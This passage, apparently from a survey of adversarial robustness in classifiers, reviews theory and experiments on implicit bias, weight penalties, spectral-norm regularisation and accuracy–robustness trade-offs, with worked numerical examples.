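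*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both limitations by assuming that the data form k clusters. Each cluster has a mean of length √d, the means are nearly at right angles, and all the points in a cluster share a label. Clusters with different labels are therefore about √d apart, so the data allow a robust classifier. Given at least k·ln²(d) training examples, every KKT point classifies new inputs correctly with high probability. A network with one neuron per cluster does too, and changing its answer takes a perturbation longer than √d/8. But a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes the trained network's answer on almost all new inputs.

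Frei and colleagues build this perturbation by adding up all the cluster means, with a plus sign for positive clusters and a minus sign for negative ones, and scaling the sum down to a short vector z. Subtracting z from a positive input, or adding it to a negative one, changes the predicted class. A linear classifier with weights proportional to the same signed sum shows why such a short vector is enough.

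Suppose d is 1,000,000 and there are 1,600 clusters with orthogonal means of length 1,000, and scale the classifier so that its score at the centre of a positive cluster is 1. Subtracting 1/1,600 of every signed mean lowers the score by 1/1,600 for each cluster, or by 1 in total. Each of these 1,600 steps has length 0.625, but because they are at right angles, their combined length is only 25. An attacker who moved only along the input's own cluster mean would have to move the full 1,000. Against the robust network, an attacker has to move roughly that far, because the network's neurons for other clusters are inactive near the input. Frei and colleagues prove that a KKT network, although it isn't linear, is sensitive to all k directions at once.

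The vector z depends only on the cluster means and labels, so the same vector, apart from its sign, works on almost every input and on every network that gradient flow could reach in this setting. This fits two common observations about real networks, that one perturbation can fool a network on many images and that it can often fool other networks too.

A perfect fit doesn't cause this fragility by itself. Frei and colleagues point out that the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, also fits the training set perfectly. If the clusters are tight, changing the rule's answer takes a perturbation of order √d.

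In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe what gradient descent learns instead. They assume orthogonal cluster means, very small initial weights and fixed output weights. After on the order of 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate, each hidden neuron's weights are close to a multiple of the average of all the cluster means in one class. The network has learned two averages, one for each class, and no neuron represents a single cluster. Its robust accuracy at a radius of order √(d/k) is close to zero and stays there until the number of steps is exponential in roughly √k.

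The order of events in training is evidence against Goodhart's law as an explanation. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) divides training from small weights into two phases. The neurons first turn towards particular directions while their weights are still tiny. The weights then grow along those directions, and this growth lowers the loss. The directions that make the network fragile are therefore in place before the loss has fallen far. Within the period that Li and colleagues' theorem covers, training longer doesn't remove the fragility, but the theorem gives no reason to think that stopping earlier would have prevented it.

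### Labels and activations that change the outcome

Gradient descent can find the robust network if the training labels identify each input's cluster. Li and colleagues train a similar network to predict which of the k clusters an input belongs to, then add up the predicted probabilities for the clusters in each class. Each neuron now aligns with one cluster mean, and the resulting two-class classifier withstands perturbations of order √d. The more detailed labels don't guarantee robustness by themselves. Li and colleagues also construct a fragile network that predicts the clusters almost perfectly, with very low loss. With these labels, the implicit bias of gradient descent makes the network more robust.

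Li and colleagues tested the idea by training ResNet18 networks from scratch to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST, and one group of five classes from the other in CIFAR-10. The networks trained on all ten original labels kept higher accuracy under ℓ2 attacks than those trained on only two.

Changing the activation function can have a similar effect without extra labels. Min and Vidal use a polynomial ReLU, in which a neuron's output for an input x of length 1 is

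ReLU(w·x) · cos^(p−1)(x, w),

where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. With p = 1, this is the ordinary ReLU. A larger p reduces the neuron's response to inputs that point in other directions.

In the first phase of training, each cluster mean that activates a neuron pulls on it with a strength proportional to cos^(p−1) of the angle between them. Suppose a neuron lies between two orthogonal means of the same class, with cosines of 0.8 and 0.6. With p = 1, the two pulls are equal, so the neuron turns towards the average of the means. With p = 2, their ratio is 0.8 to 0.6, which matches the neuron's current direction, so it doesn't turn. With p = 3, the ratio rises to 0.64 to 0.36, so the neuron turns towards the nearer mean.

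Min and Vidal scale the inputs so that the cluster means have length 1. A classifier built from the two class averages then fails at a perturbation radius of about 1/√K, where K is the number of clusters, or 0.22 for 20 clusters. A classifier built from the individual cluster means, with p of at least 2, withstands perturbations of radius up to nearly √2/2, or about 0.71. In the 2024 paper, Min and Vidal proved these radii for classifiers they constructed by hand. They only conjectured that training would find these classifiers, though their simulations supported this.

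In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) then proved the conjecture for the polynomial ReLU with p above 2. They also showed that no classifier can withstand perturbations of radius √2/2 on such data, so the trained network is close to the best possible. The most accurate classifier for these data is also nearly the most robust, so the data don't require a choice between accuracy and robustness. The proof assumes small, balanced initial weights, equally many examples from each cluster and squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy.

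The idea also helped on real images that don't satisfy the assumptions. In the 2024 paper, networks trained to separate odd from even MNIST digits withstood ℓ∞ attacks better as p increased, and those with p above 1 were slightly more accurate on unperturbed images. But their neurons didn't learn the individual digits, so the proof doesn't explain the improvement. Min and Vidal suggest that the hidden layer kept more distinct patterns within each class. Very large values of p don't work, because nearly all the outputs and gradients vanish.

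### How slowly the margin grows

Even when gradient descent is moving towards the most robust network, it can take an impractically long time to get there. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, prove this for a network with two ReLU neurons,

f(x) = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂),

and two training points, −1 and +1, with opposite labels. The best decision boundary is at 0, which gives a distance margin of 1. Gradient descent does converge to this boundary. But for almost all initial weights that give a loss below 0.5, the shortfall from the best margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps.

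Once each neuron is active at only one training point, the boundary is at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂). The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the initial weights and is almost never zero, so the boundary approaches 0 only because the denominator grows. The denominator grows like ln t because the gradient shrinks along with the loss.

The following values come from applying their update rules with a step size of 0.05, initial weights of 2.5 and −0.5, and zero biases. In their simulations, about a tenth of the runs that fitted both points started with weights at least this unbalanced.

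| Steps | Training loss | Distance margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| 100,000 | 0.0002 | 0.90 |
| 2 billion | 0.00000001 | 0.95 |
| 10⁴⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴³ | 0.99 |

The margin starts at its best value only because zero biases happen to put the boundary at 0. Over the first 500 steps, the loss falls by a factor of ten and the margin shrinks by 17 per cent. This resembles the strong form of Goodhart's law, and stopping earlier would leave a more robust classifier. Further training then increases the margin again, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 20,000 times as many steps as training has taken so far.

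Linear classifiers approach their largest margin at the same logarithmic rate, so their guarantee describes a limit that real training runs may not get near. Normalised gradient descent, which takes larger steps as the loss falls, reduces the shortfall in proportion to 1/t in linear models. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that in non-linear networks such large steps can overshoot and permanently switch off ReLU neurons. They also argue, without proof, that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, since they can contain this small network.

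Converging slowly to the right solution may harm robustness much less than converging to the wrong one. In the two-neuron example, the margin never falls more than 17 per cent below its best value. In the cluster example, averaging reduces the tolerable perturbation by a factor of about √k, which is 40 for 1,600 clusters.

### How far the two-layer theorems reach

The theorems about fragile networks assume two classes, one trained hidden layer and clusters at nearly right angles. Some of them require far more dimensions than real images have. Frei and colleagues let each coordinate vary around its cluster mean with a standard deviation of up to 1. At that maximum, their main assumption requires about 1.4 million input dimensions even for two clusters, while the ImageNet inputs discussed earlier have 150,528. The assumption can hold in fewer dimensions if there is much less noise. For example,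 if the means are exactly orthogonal and the standard deviation is 1/√d, it allows nine clusters in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

The effect seems to occur under much weaker conditions than the proofs require. Li and colleagues' theorem requires the dimension to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that would suggest ten billion dimensions if the hidden constant were 1. In their simulation, which used ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1, the neurons still learned class averages. In a similar simulation with 20 clusters, Min and Vidal found that ReLU networks stayed fragile even with four layers. Replacing ReLU with tanh, another common activation, didn't help either.

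It's less clear how much averaging contributes to the fragility of ordinary image classifiers. Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment suggests that merging classes makes a network more fragile. But standard CIFAR-10 training uses all ten labels, and the ResNet-56 trained on them still misclassified an image after a change of length 0.07. Averaging could explain its fragility if each class contains many unlabelled clusters, such as images that share a pose or background, but none of these experiments tests that.

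## What penalising the weights does to accuracy and robustness

Adding a penalty on the weights to the loss is another way to choose among models that fit the training data well. Unlike an optimiser's implicit bias, a penalty can keep a model from fitting the training set exactly, so varying its strength tests whether giving up some fit makes predictions more stable. For linear models, this question has an exact answer, which depends partly on whether the penalty and the attack use matching norms.

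### Matching the penalty to the attack

A perturbation δ changes the signed score y(w·x + b) of a linear classifier by y(w·δ). The most damage an attacker can do depends on the dual norm of the weights, which Faghri and colleagues define as

‖w‖_* = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 of |w·δ|.

Scaling a perturbation of size 1 up to size ε multiplies its effect by ε, so no perturbation within the radius can lower the signed score by more than ε‖w‖_*. An attacker can reach this limit by taking the δ that gives the maximum and choosing its sign to work against the label. The worst signed score within the radius is therefore exactly

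y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖_*.

If this number is positive, the prediction is correct and stable. The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are duals of each other.

An ℓ2 penalty therefore suits defence against ℓ2 attacks, and an ℓ1 penalty, which is on the sum of the absolute weights, against ℓ∞ attacks. In the earlier problem with one strong coordinate and 100 weak ones, the ℓ2 penalty gives the same fit as gradient descent, and the ℓ1 penalty the same fit as coordinate descent, when the penalties are vanishingly small. The ℓ1 fit's ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is more than five times the ℓ2 fit's.

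That comparison concerns training examples. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) calculate how much the match matters on new inputs. They train linear classifiers adversarially on Gaussian data and tune the strength of each penalty. Against ℓ∞ attacks, the ℓ1 penalty does better than the ℓ2 penalty when training examples are scarce and the attack radius is large. Its advantage comes from the fragility gap, which tends to zero as data become scarcer under the ℓ1 penalty but not under the others tested. However, no classifier is accurate with so little data, even if its fragility gap is small.

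Vilucchio and colleagues also vary the exponent r in a penalty on Σ|w_i|^r, with as many examples as dimensions. The best exponent falls smoothly from 2 towards 1 as the radius grows, so neither standard penalty (r = 1 or r = 2) is best at intermediate radii. Their generalisation bound is consistent with this, since it contains a term that grows with ε times the largest dual norm the penalty allows.

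### Support vector machines as robust classifiers

For one classical method, a penalty on the weights is mathematically the same as protection against an attacker. A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), where s is the signed score. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, consider an attacker who may perturb the training examples as long as the sizes of all the perturbations add up to at most c. If no linear classifier gets every training example right, the total hinge loss after the worst such attack is

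c‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − s_i),

where the attacker's norm is the dual of the norm in the penalty. Training against this attacker and training with the penalty therefore give the same classifier.

The hinge loss rises by at most 1 when the signed score falls by 1, and a total perturbation of c can lower the signed scores by at most c‖w‖ in total. The attack can therefore add at most c‖w‖ to the total loss. Because the classifier gets at least one example wrong, the attacker can reach this limit by applying the whole perturbation to that example, where the loss rises by exactly 1 for each unit the score falls.

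The condition that no classifier fits the data matters because large networks usually fit all their training data. When a linear classifier can fit the data, the penalty gives only an upper bound on the attacked loss. For example, if every signed score is 5 and c‖w‖ is 1, the worst attack leaves every score at 4 or more, so the hinge loss is still zero, but the penalised loss is 1. Xu and colleagues note that some common kernels, which map inputs to a space with many more dimensions, always make the training set linearly separable.

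The shared budget is a more serious limit for anyone who wants a certificate. With 1,000 training examples and c = 1, an attacker who divides the budget equally can move each example by only 0.001. Moving every example by 1 would take a budget of 1,000. The equivalence explains why penalised classifiers tend to tolerate disturbances, but it doesn't guarantee that the prediction for a new input stays the same within a stated radius.

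When the attacker may move every example by ε, the penalty appears inside the loss instead. For a linear classifier and the logistic loss, adversarial training minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(−s + ε‖w‖_*)).

If ε‖w‖_* is 1, the penalty inside the loss adds less than 0.0001 to the loss on an example with a signed score of 10, but almost 1 when the score is −10. A penalty outside the loss adds the same amount whatever the scores are. The inner penalty can therefore fade once the classifier is confidently right, which Ian Goodfellow and co-workers had suggested was an advantage of adversarial training. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor reply in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) that it fades only when ε is small. When ε is larger, many attacked examples stay in the region where the loss is nearly linear, so the penalty keeps shrinking the weights.

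Kernel methods add another difficulty because their penalty limits changes in the kernel's feature space, not directly in the input. Xu and colleagues show that protection in the feature space carries over to the input, but the protected radius depends on the kernel. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) tested ridge-penalised kernel regression and found no single best penalty strength. Stronger penalties improved robustness to larger perturbations on three sets of small greyscale images, but gave no consistent benefit on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

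### A ridge penalty can help even without noise

The usual reason for penalising the weights is that some labels are wrong, and a model that fits them exactly learns their errors. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) proves that a penalty can improve robustness even when every label is correct.

Their first theorem concerns linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. The inputs are Gaussian with independent coordinates, and the correct answer is u·x for some unknown vector u of length 1. Ridge regression chooses the weights w to minimise the average squared error plus λ‖w‖². As λ tends to zero, w approaches the shortest vector that fits the training data exactly, which is also the solution gradient descent finds when it starts from zero. At test time, an attacker may add to x any δ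 of ℓ2 length at most ε that is at right angles to u, so the perturbation never changes the correct answer.

The error in w has a component along u and a component orthogonal to it. Let A be the squared difference between w and u along the direction of u, and let P be the squared length of the part of w orthogonal to u. A new Gaussian input x gives an expected squared error of

standard risk R = A + P.

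The attacker can exploit only the orthogonal part. The worst perturbation adds ε√P to the absolute error on every input. Expanding the square and using the average absolute value of a Gaussian variable, √(2R/π), gives

robust risk = R + ε²P + ε · √(8PR/π).

Standard risk weights A and P equally, while robust risk gives P extra weight. A penalty that slightly increases A and reduces P can therefore raise the standard risk and lower the robust risk.

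The theorem gives the limits of A and P as the number of dimensions d and the number of examples n grow in a fixed ratio. They depend on a function m that describes the spread of the training inputs across directions:

A = (λ · m(−λ))² and R = λ² · m′(−λ).

For d/n = 2, the formula for m simplifies to λ · m(−λ) = (1 − λ + √(1 + 6λ + λ²))/4. At λ = 0.2 this is 0.574, so A is 0.330. R is 0.517, which leaves 0.188 for P. The next table gives the same calculation for other penalties, with ε = 0.4. The training error follows from the same function and is scaled so that always predicting zero has an error of 1.

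| Penalty λ | Training error | Error along u (A) | Orthogonal error (P) | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact fit) | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.766 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.294 | 0.212 | 0.506 | 0.749 |
| 0.2 | 0.011 | 0.330 | 0.188 | 0.517 | 0.746 |
| 1 | 0.104 | 0.500 | 0.104 | 0.604 | 0.780 |

In the first row, the training inputs span only half of the dimensions, and the shortest exact fit is the projection of u onto that half. The projection has squared length 0.5, but its component along u is only half of u, so the fit has a part orthogonal to u even though the labels contain no noise.

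As λ decreases from 0.2 in the table, the training error falls from 0.011 to zero and the standard risk improves, but the robust risk gets slightly worse, by about 3 per cent. This is the strong form of Goodhart's law for robustness. A penalty of 1 does more harm than good on both measures of risk, because the loss of accuracy along u outweighs the gain in the orthogonal directions.

The best penalty grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples. Donhauser and colleagues confirmed the predictions in simulations with 1,000 examples, so the result does not require infinitely large data sets. It holds only when the learner cannot identify u exactly. With more noiseless examples than dimensions, the exact fit would recover u and leave the attacker nothing to exploit.

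### Robust training can overfit too

Donhauser and colleagues found a larger conflict in classification. They trained linear classifiers adversarially on 1,000 examples in 8,000 dimensions, using ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 0.1. The correct label was the sign of the first coordinate. With so many dimensions, a classifier can get every training example right under every allowed perturbation. Reducing the ridge penalty well beyond the point where the classifiers achieved this raised both standard and robust error on new inputs.

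Running gradient descent without a penalty had the same effect, and stopping it earlier gave a more accurate and more robust classifier. This closely matches the strong form of Goodhart's law. The data, model and radius stay fixed, and the proof gap cannot widen because the worst perturbation of a linear classifier has an exact formula. But the measure that failed was the training loss under attack, a better proxy for robustness than the ordinary loss.

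Adversarial training introduces some label noise, because about 8 per cent of inputs lie within 0.1 of the true boundary and an example moved across it keeps its old label. This noise does not fully explain the result, since the classifiers still overfitted when Donhauser and colleagues repeated the training with perturbations that left the first coordinate unchanged. They then proved formulas for the limiting errors when the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The limiting standard error, for example, is the angle between w and the true direction, divided by π. The formulas have no simple closed form, but their numerical solutions show the same benefit from a ridge penalty, and simulations agree.

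When Donhauser and colleagues deliberately flipped a moderate share of training labels, an unpenalised classifier became more robust because it could no longer fit every example. A well-chosen ridge penalty worked better, and they don't recommend wrong labels as a defence. They also saw gains from early stopping in small neural networks that distinguished ones from threes in a cleaned version of MNIST.

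These results are compatible with the fact that, without an attack in training, a vanishing ridge penalty gives the largest possible margin. The margin is measured on the training examples, while the risk is measured on new inputs. A small calculation shows that the largest margin may not give the lowest risk, even with ℓ2 perturbations and a matching ℓ2 penalty.

Suppose a training set has 100 examples, each with one signal coordinate that agrees with its label. The signal has size 0.1 in half the examples and 1 in the rest. Each example also has a nuisance part of length 10 that is unrelated to the label and orthogonal to every other nuisance part. The following values are for classifiers with a weight vector of length 1 and no bias. The new example has a signal of size 1 and a nuisance part orthogonal to those in the training set.

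| Classifier | Smallest training margin | Distance margin of the new example |
|---|---|---|
| Signal coordinate only | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Logistic regression, very strong ridge penalty | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression, vanishing ridge penalty | 1.12 | 0.41 |

The classifier with the largest training margin also has the smallest distance between the new example and the boundary. This maximum-margin classifier pushes the weak-signal training examples further from the boundary by putting weight on their individual nuisance parts, which are useless for new inputs. A very strong penalty keeps all the scores near zero, where every example has almost the same influence on the weights. The weights then depend mainly on the average example, which has a stronger signal than the hardest examples.

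Donhauser and colleagues give a similar explanation for their classifiers. A weak penalty favours increasing the smallest margin, while a strong one favours increasing the average margin and leads to sparser weights, which are more robust to ℓ∞ attacks. They conjecture that a stronger ridge penalty leads to sparser weights, and their simulations support this.

### Why weight decay is a loose control on deep networks

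Deep-learning practitioners usually apply the ridge penalty to every layer and call it weight decay. The penalised norm is also the Lipschitz constant in a linear classifier, but the two can differ greatly in a deep network. The sum of squared weights in a layer equals the sum of its squared singular values, the factors by which the weight matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions. The spectral norm is only the largest singular value.

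A 100-by-100 matrix with squared weights adding up to 100 could stretch all directions by a factor of 1 or a single direction by a factor of 10. The weight decay penalty is the same for both. Over ten such layers, the product of the spectral norms would be 1 in the first case and ten billion in the second. Which case training moves towards depends on the training loss, which may be lower with a few strongly stretched directions if they separate the classes well.

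Weight decay affects which examples influence training. Galloway and colleagues argue that small weights matter only through their effect on the loss, because rescaling the scores does not move the decision boundary. Shrinking all the weights of a ten-layer ReLU network without biases by 10 per cent reduces a logit margin of 5 to 1.74. With two classes, this makes the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the scores about 22 times larger. The boundary therefore continues to depend on correctly classified examples, not just the few hardest ones.

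Normalisation layers weaken even this effect. Such a layer rescales its inputs to a standard spread. Multiplying the weights just before it by 0.1 cuts their spectral norm tenfold but barely changes the network's output, because the layer then divides by a spread that is also ten times smaller. Weight decay on those weights mainly changes training, because a gradient step of a given size turns a short weight vector further than a long one. In any network with normalisation, a smaller weight norm is thus poor evidence of a smaller Lipschitz constant.

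Practitioners also credit weight decay with stabilising training, which is different from making predictions stable. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, measured the sharpness of the loss, or how steeply it curves as the weights change. In a fully connected network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, weight decay of 0.02 held the sharpness at about 80, compared with a standard estimate of almost 100. The inputs stayed fixed, so the experiment does not show how weight decay affects predictions on perturbed images.

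### Measured effects of weight decay

Galloway and colleagues compared weight decay with adversarial training on logistic regression, where the attack is exact. They trained the model to distinguish threes from sevens in MNIST and allowed each pixel to change by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline comes from earlier work by Goodfellow and colleagues. The class-mean version started from the difference between the average three and the average seven.

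| Training method | Error on clean images (%) | Error under ℓ∞ attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.6 | 99 |
| ℓ2 weight decay, class-mean start | 4 | 59 |
| ℓ2 weight decay, random start | about 4 | 64 |
| ℓ1 weight decay, random start | about 4 | 43 |
| Adversarial training | about 4 | about 29 |

All four alternatives lost a little standard accuracy but were much more robust. The ℓ1 penalty did better than the ℓ2 penalty at the same strength, as expected for an ℓ∞ attack, because ℓ1 is the dual norm of ℓ∞. Adversarial training did best at the radius it was trained for, which is hard to reconcile with Galloway and colleagues' conclusion that weight decay is the sounder method.

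The case for ℓ2 weight decay rests on other attacks. Setting about 20 carefully chosen pixels to their maximum value reduced the adversarially trained classifier to chance. The classifier with ℓ2 weight decay was reasonably robust to both this attack and the original one, and its accuracy fell more gradually as the perturbations grew. The linear theory explains why: concentrating the weights on a few pixels protects against small changes across the whole image but makes the classifier more vulnerable to large changes in those few pixels. A very strong ℓ1 penalty cut the error under the original attack to 25 per cent, but it concentrates the weights in the same way.

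In deep networks, most of the evidence concerns weight decay added to adversarial training. In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2023) trained a Wide ResNet, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, trying many fixed penalties. With weak penalties, accuracy under attack on held-out images declined late in training. Strong penalties prevented this decline but also kept the network from fitting the attacked training images, which reduced robustness. Even the best fixed penalty, 0.00089, left some late overfitting.

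Their alternative adjusts the penalty at every step. If g is the gradient of the loss and w the vector of all weights, the penalty coefficient becomes

λ_t = k · ‖g‖ / ‖w‖.

The pull towards zero is then always k times as strong as the pull from the loss, or 2.2 per cent as strong with k = 0.022, the value used for CIFAR-10. With a fixed coefficient, this ratio can change during training. If the weights have norm 30 and the coefficient is 0.00089, the ratio rises from 2.7 to 27 per cent as the gradient norm shrinks from 1 to 0.1.

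Ghiasi and colleagues compared the best fixed and adaptive settings on six data sets and tested the networks with AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks. Each cell shows the result for the fixed penalty first, then the adaptive one.

| Data set | Standard accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Norm of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.31 → 87.08 | 45.19 → 50.03 | 35.58 → 7.11 |
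| CIFAR-100 | 60.15 → 61.39 | 22.53 → 27.15 | 51.32 → 13.41 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 47.87 → 48.46 | 16.73 → 19.74 | 25.62 → 15.01 |
| SVHN | 92.04 → 93.04 | 44.16 → 47.10 | 102.11 → 5.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.96 → 85.42 | 78.73 → 79.24 | 14.39 → 9.05 |
| Flowers | 90.98 → 90.39 | 32.35 → 39.22 | 19.94 → 13.87 |

Accuracy under attack rose on all six data sets, and standard accuracy rose on five. A better penalty can therefore improve both, at least for adversarially trained networks that overfit. On four data sets, including CIFAR-10, the adaptive method also reached a lower value of the objective that training with the fixed penalty was meant to minimise. Part of its success therefore seems to come from better optimisation rather than from accepting a worse fit.

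The smaller norms don't show that the networks had smaller Lipschitz constants, because Wide ResNets contain normalisation layers. Ghiasi and colleagues also didn't compute certificates. Both settings in the comparison include adversarial training, so the experiments don't show how much effect weight decay would have without it.

### Penalties on spectral norms and correlations

A penalty can target the spectral norm more directly. In 2017, Yuichi Yoshida and Takeru Miyato proposed penalising the squared spectral norm of each layer, which they estimated by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the weight matrix and its transpose. That year, Moustapha Cissé and colleagues introduced Parseval networks, which keep the rows or columns of each weight matrix nearly perpendicular to one another and nearly of length 1. Their penalty measures how far WᵀW, or WWᵀ for a wide matrix, is from the identity.

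A layer with singular values of 3, 1 and 0.5 illustrates the difference between the penalties. The numbers below are the rates at which gradient descent would reduce each singular value, up to a constant factor for each penalty.

| Penalty | Singular value 3 | Singular value 1 | Singular value 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Spectral norm | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Orthogonality | 24 | 0 | −0.375 |

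Weight decay shrinks every direction by the same proportion, including those that carry useful information. The spectral penalty acts only on the most stretched direction. The orthogonality penalty lowers large singular values and raises small ones, so it limits the Lipschitz constant without letting signals fade as they pass through many layers. However, it restricts the layer more, since a task may need a matrix that ignores some directions.

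Claims that such penalties improve robustness depend on the strength of the attacks used to test them. Galloway and colleagues criticise the Parseval experiments for relying on single-step attacks. These attacks follow a straight-line approximation of the loss and can fail on a network that a stronger attack would fool.

Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, study a classifier that adds random noise to both the input and the weights and returns the most common answer. They prove a bound on its error on new data that holds under perturbations up to a certified radius. The radius grows with the winning class's share of the votes and shrinks as the product of the layers' spectral norms grows. The error bound also depends on the spectral norms, so reducing them may help both accuracy and robustness if everything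 else stays the same.

To turn this into a penalty, Jin and colleagues use an upper bound on the squared spectral norm. For each row of the weight matrix, they add up the absolute inner products with every row, including itself, and take the largest total. Each inner product is the two rows' lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. Weight decay already limits the lengths, so they penalise the cosines. For example, a matrix with two perpendicular rows of length 1 has a spectral norm of 1. Increasing the cosine between the rows to 0.8 raises the norm to 1.34 without changing the sum of squared weights.

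The method estimates the cosines from the noise that training already adds to the inputs. It removes the network's non-linear parts, which leaves a single matrix equal to the product of all the layers, and measures the correlations between the outputs. Jin and colleagues calculated this once per epoch, which lengthened training by only 2.1 per cent for a ResNet50 on ImageNet. Using the product has a theoretical weakness, because if one layer undoes the stretching of the layer before it, their product can have perpendicular rows even though both layers have large spectral norms.

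In tests on small networks, the product of the spectral norms fell as the penalty increased. Large penalties damaged training accuracy, so the later experiments used only weak ones. These modestly increased the certified radius on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet while keeping accuracy high. The certificates apply to the noisy vote, not to a single run of the underlying network.

Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, penalise a summary of which classes the network confuses, rather than the weights, to improve results for the worst-performing class. Their error bound still contains the product of the layers' spectral norms, so the new penalty complements control of the weights.

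### Weak guarantees and underfitting

A penalty discourages a large Lipschitz constant, but training can still produce one if it reduces the loss enough. In the earlier two-point problem, with f(x) = wx and examples at −1 and 1, adding 0.0005w² to the average loss gives a best weight of about 5.2. If the examples lie at −0.1 and 0.1 instead, the best weight under the same penalty is 16.3. The Lipschitz constant depends on the data as well as the penalty, so it can't be determined from the penalty coefficient alone.

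Weight decay limits the product of spectral norms in a network without normalisation, but the limit is too loose to be useful at realistic depths. With ten classes and all weights at zero, the cross-entropy loss is log 10, or 2.30. If training ends with a penalised loss below this, the penalty must also be below 2.30. If the penalty is 0.00025 times the sum of squared weights, that sum is at most about 9,200. Spread evenly over 28 layers, a sum of that size still allows a product of spectral norms of about 10³⁵.

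The trained network's norms may be far smaller, and a certificate can use their measured values. Penalties can therefore support certification, but a developer learns only after training whether the Lipschitz constant is small enough for the required radius, and may have to retrain with a stronger penalty. A hard constraint on each layer fixes a bound on the constant before training.

Stronger penalties eventually make the network underfit, and depth makes this more abrupt. In the two-point problem with examples at −1 and 1, a penalty of 0.25w² reduces the best weight to about 0.67, but the classifier still gets both examples right. The same classifier can be written as f(x) = abx, with two layers of one weight each. With a penalty of 0.25(a² + b²), the best choice is a = b = 0, which gives every input a score of zero. The Lipschitz constant is then as small as possible, but the network no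 longer distinguishes the classes.

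## When the data themselves force a trade-off

The conflicts between accuracy and robustness described so far depend on a shortage of data or on which fit training finds. With unlimited examples and a perfect optimiser, training accuracy would equal standard accuracy, so overfitting could no longer cause a gap between training and certified accuracy, though a fragility gap might remain.

The most accurate classifier possible, called the Bayes classifier, gives every input its most probable class. Its error rate, the Bayes error, is above zero when identical inputs can have different labels. If another classifier is more robust, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from the data, and no amount of training can remove it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) distinguishes this situation from trade-offs that disappear with infinite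 data.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's robust error, which is 100 per cent minus its robust accuracy, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation. Boundary error, which is the same as the fragility gap, is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. The equation holds for every classifier and doesn't prove that a trade-off exists. A trade-off arises only if reducing one kind of error increases the other.

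Zhang and colleagues give an example of data that force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between stripes of width ε. The Bayes classifier has no natural error, but its robust error is 100 per cent because every input is within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same answer is much less accurate, with a natural error of 50 per cent, but it is more robust because it has no boundary error, which keeps its robust error at 50 per cent too.

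Whether the stripes force a trade-off depends on their width. If they are 3ε wide, two thirds of the inputs lie within ε of an edge, and the constant classifier is still more robust than the Bayes classifier. If they are 10ε wide, the Bayes classifier's robust error is only 20 per cent. No classifier can do better, because each input up to 2ε to the left of an edge can be paired with the input 2ε to the right of that input, which has a different label. An attacker can move both to the point halfway between them, where the classifier can give only one answer. The classifier must therefore fail on at least one input in each pair, or at least 20 per cent of all inputs. The wide stripes limit robust accuracy to 80 per cent without forcing a trade-off, because the most accurate classifier is also the most robust.

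The split also led Zhang and colleagues to TRADES, a training method that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss based on how much the score can change within the radius. In the example with narrow stripes, increasing the penalty's weight moves the solution from the Bayes classifier to the constant one.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

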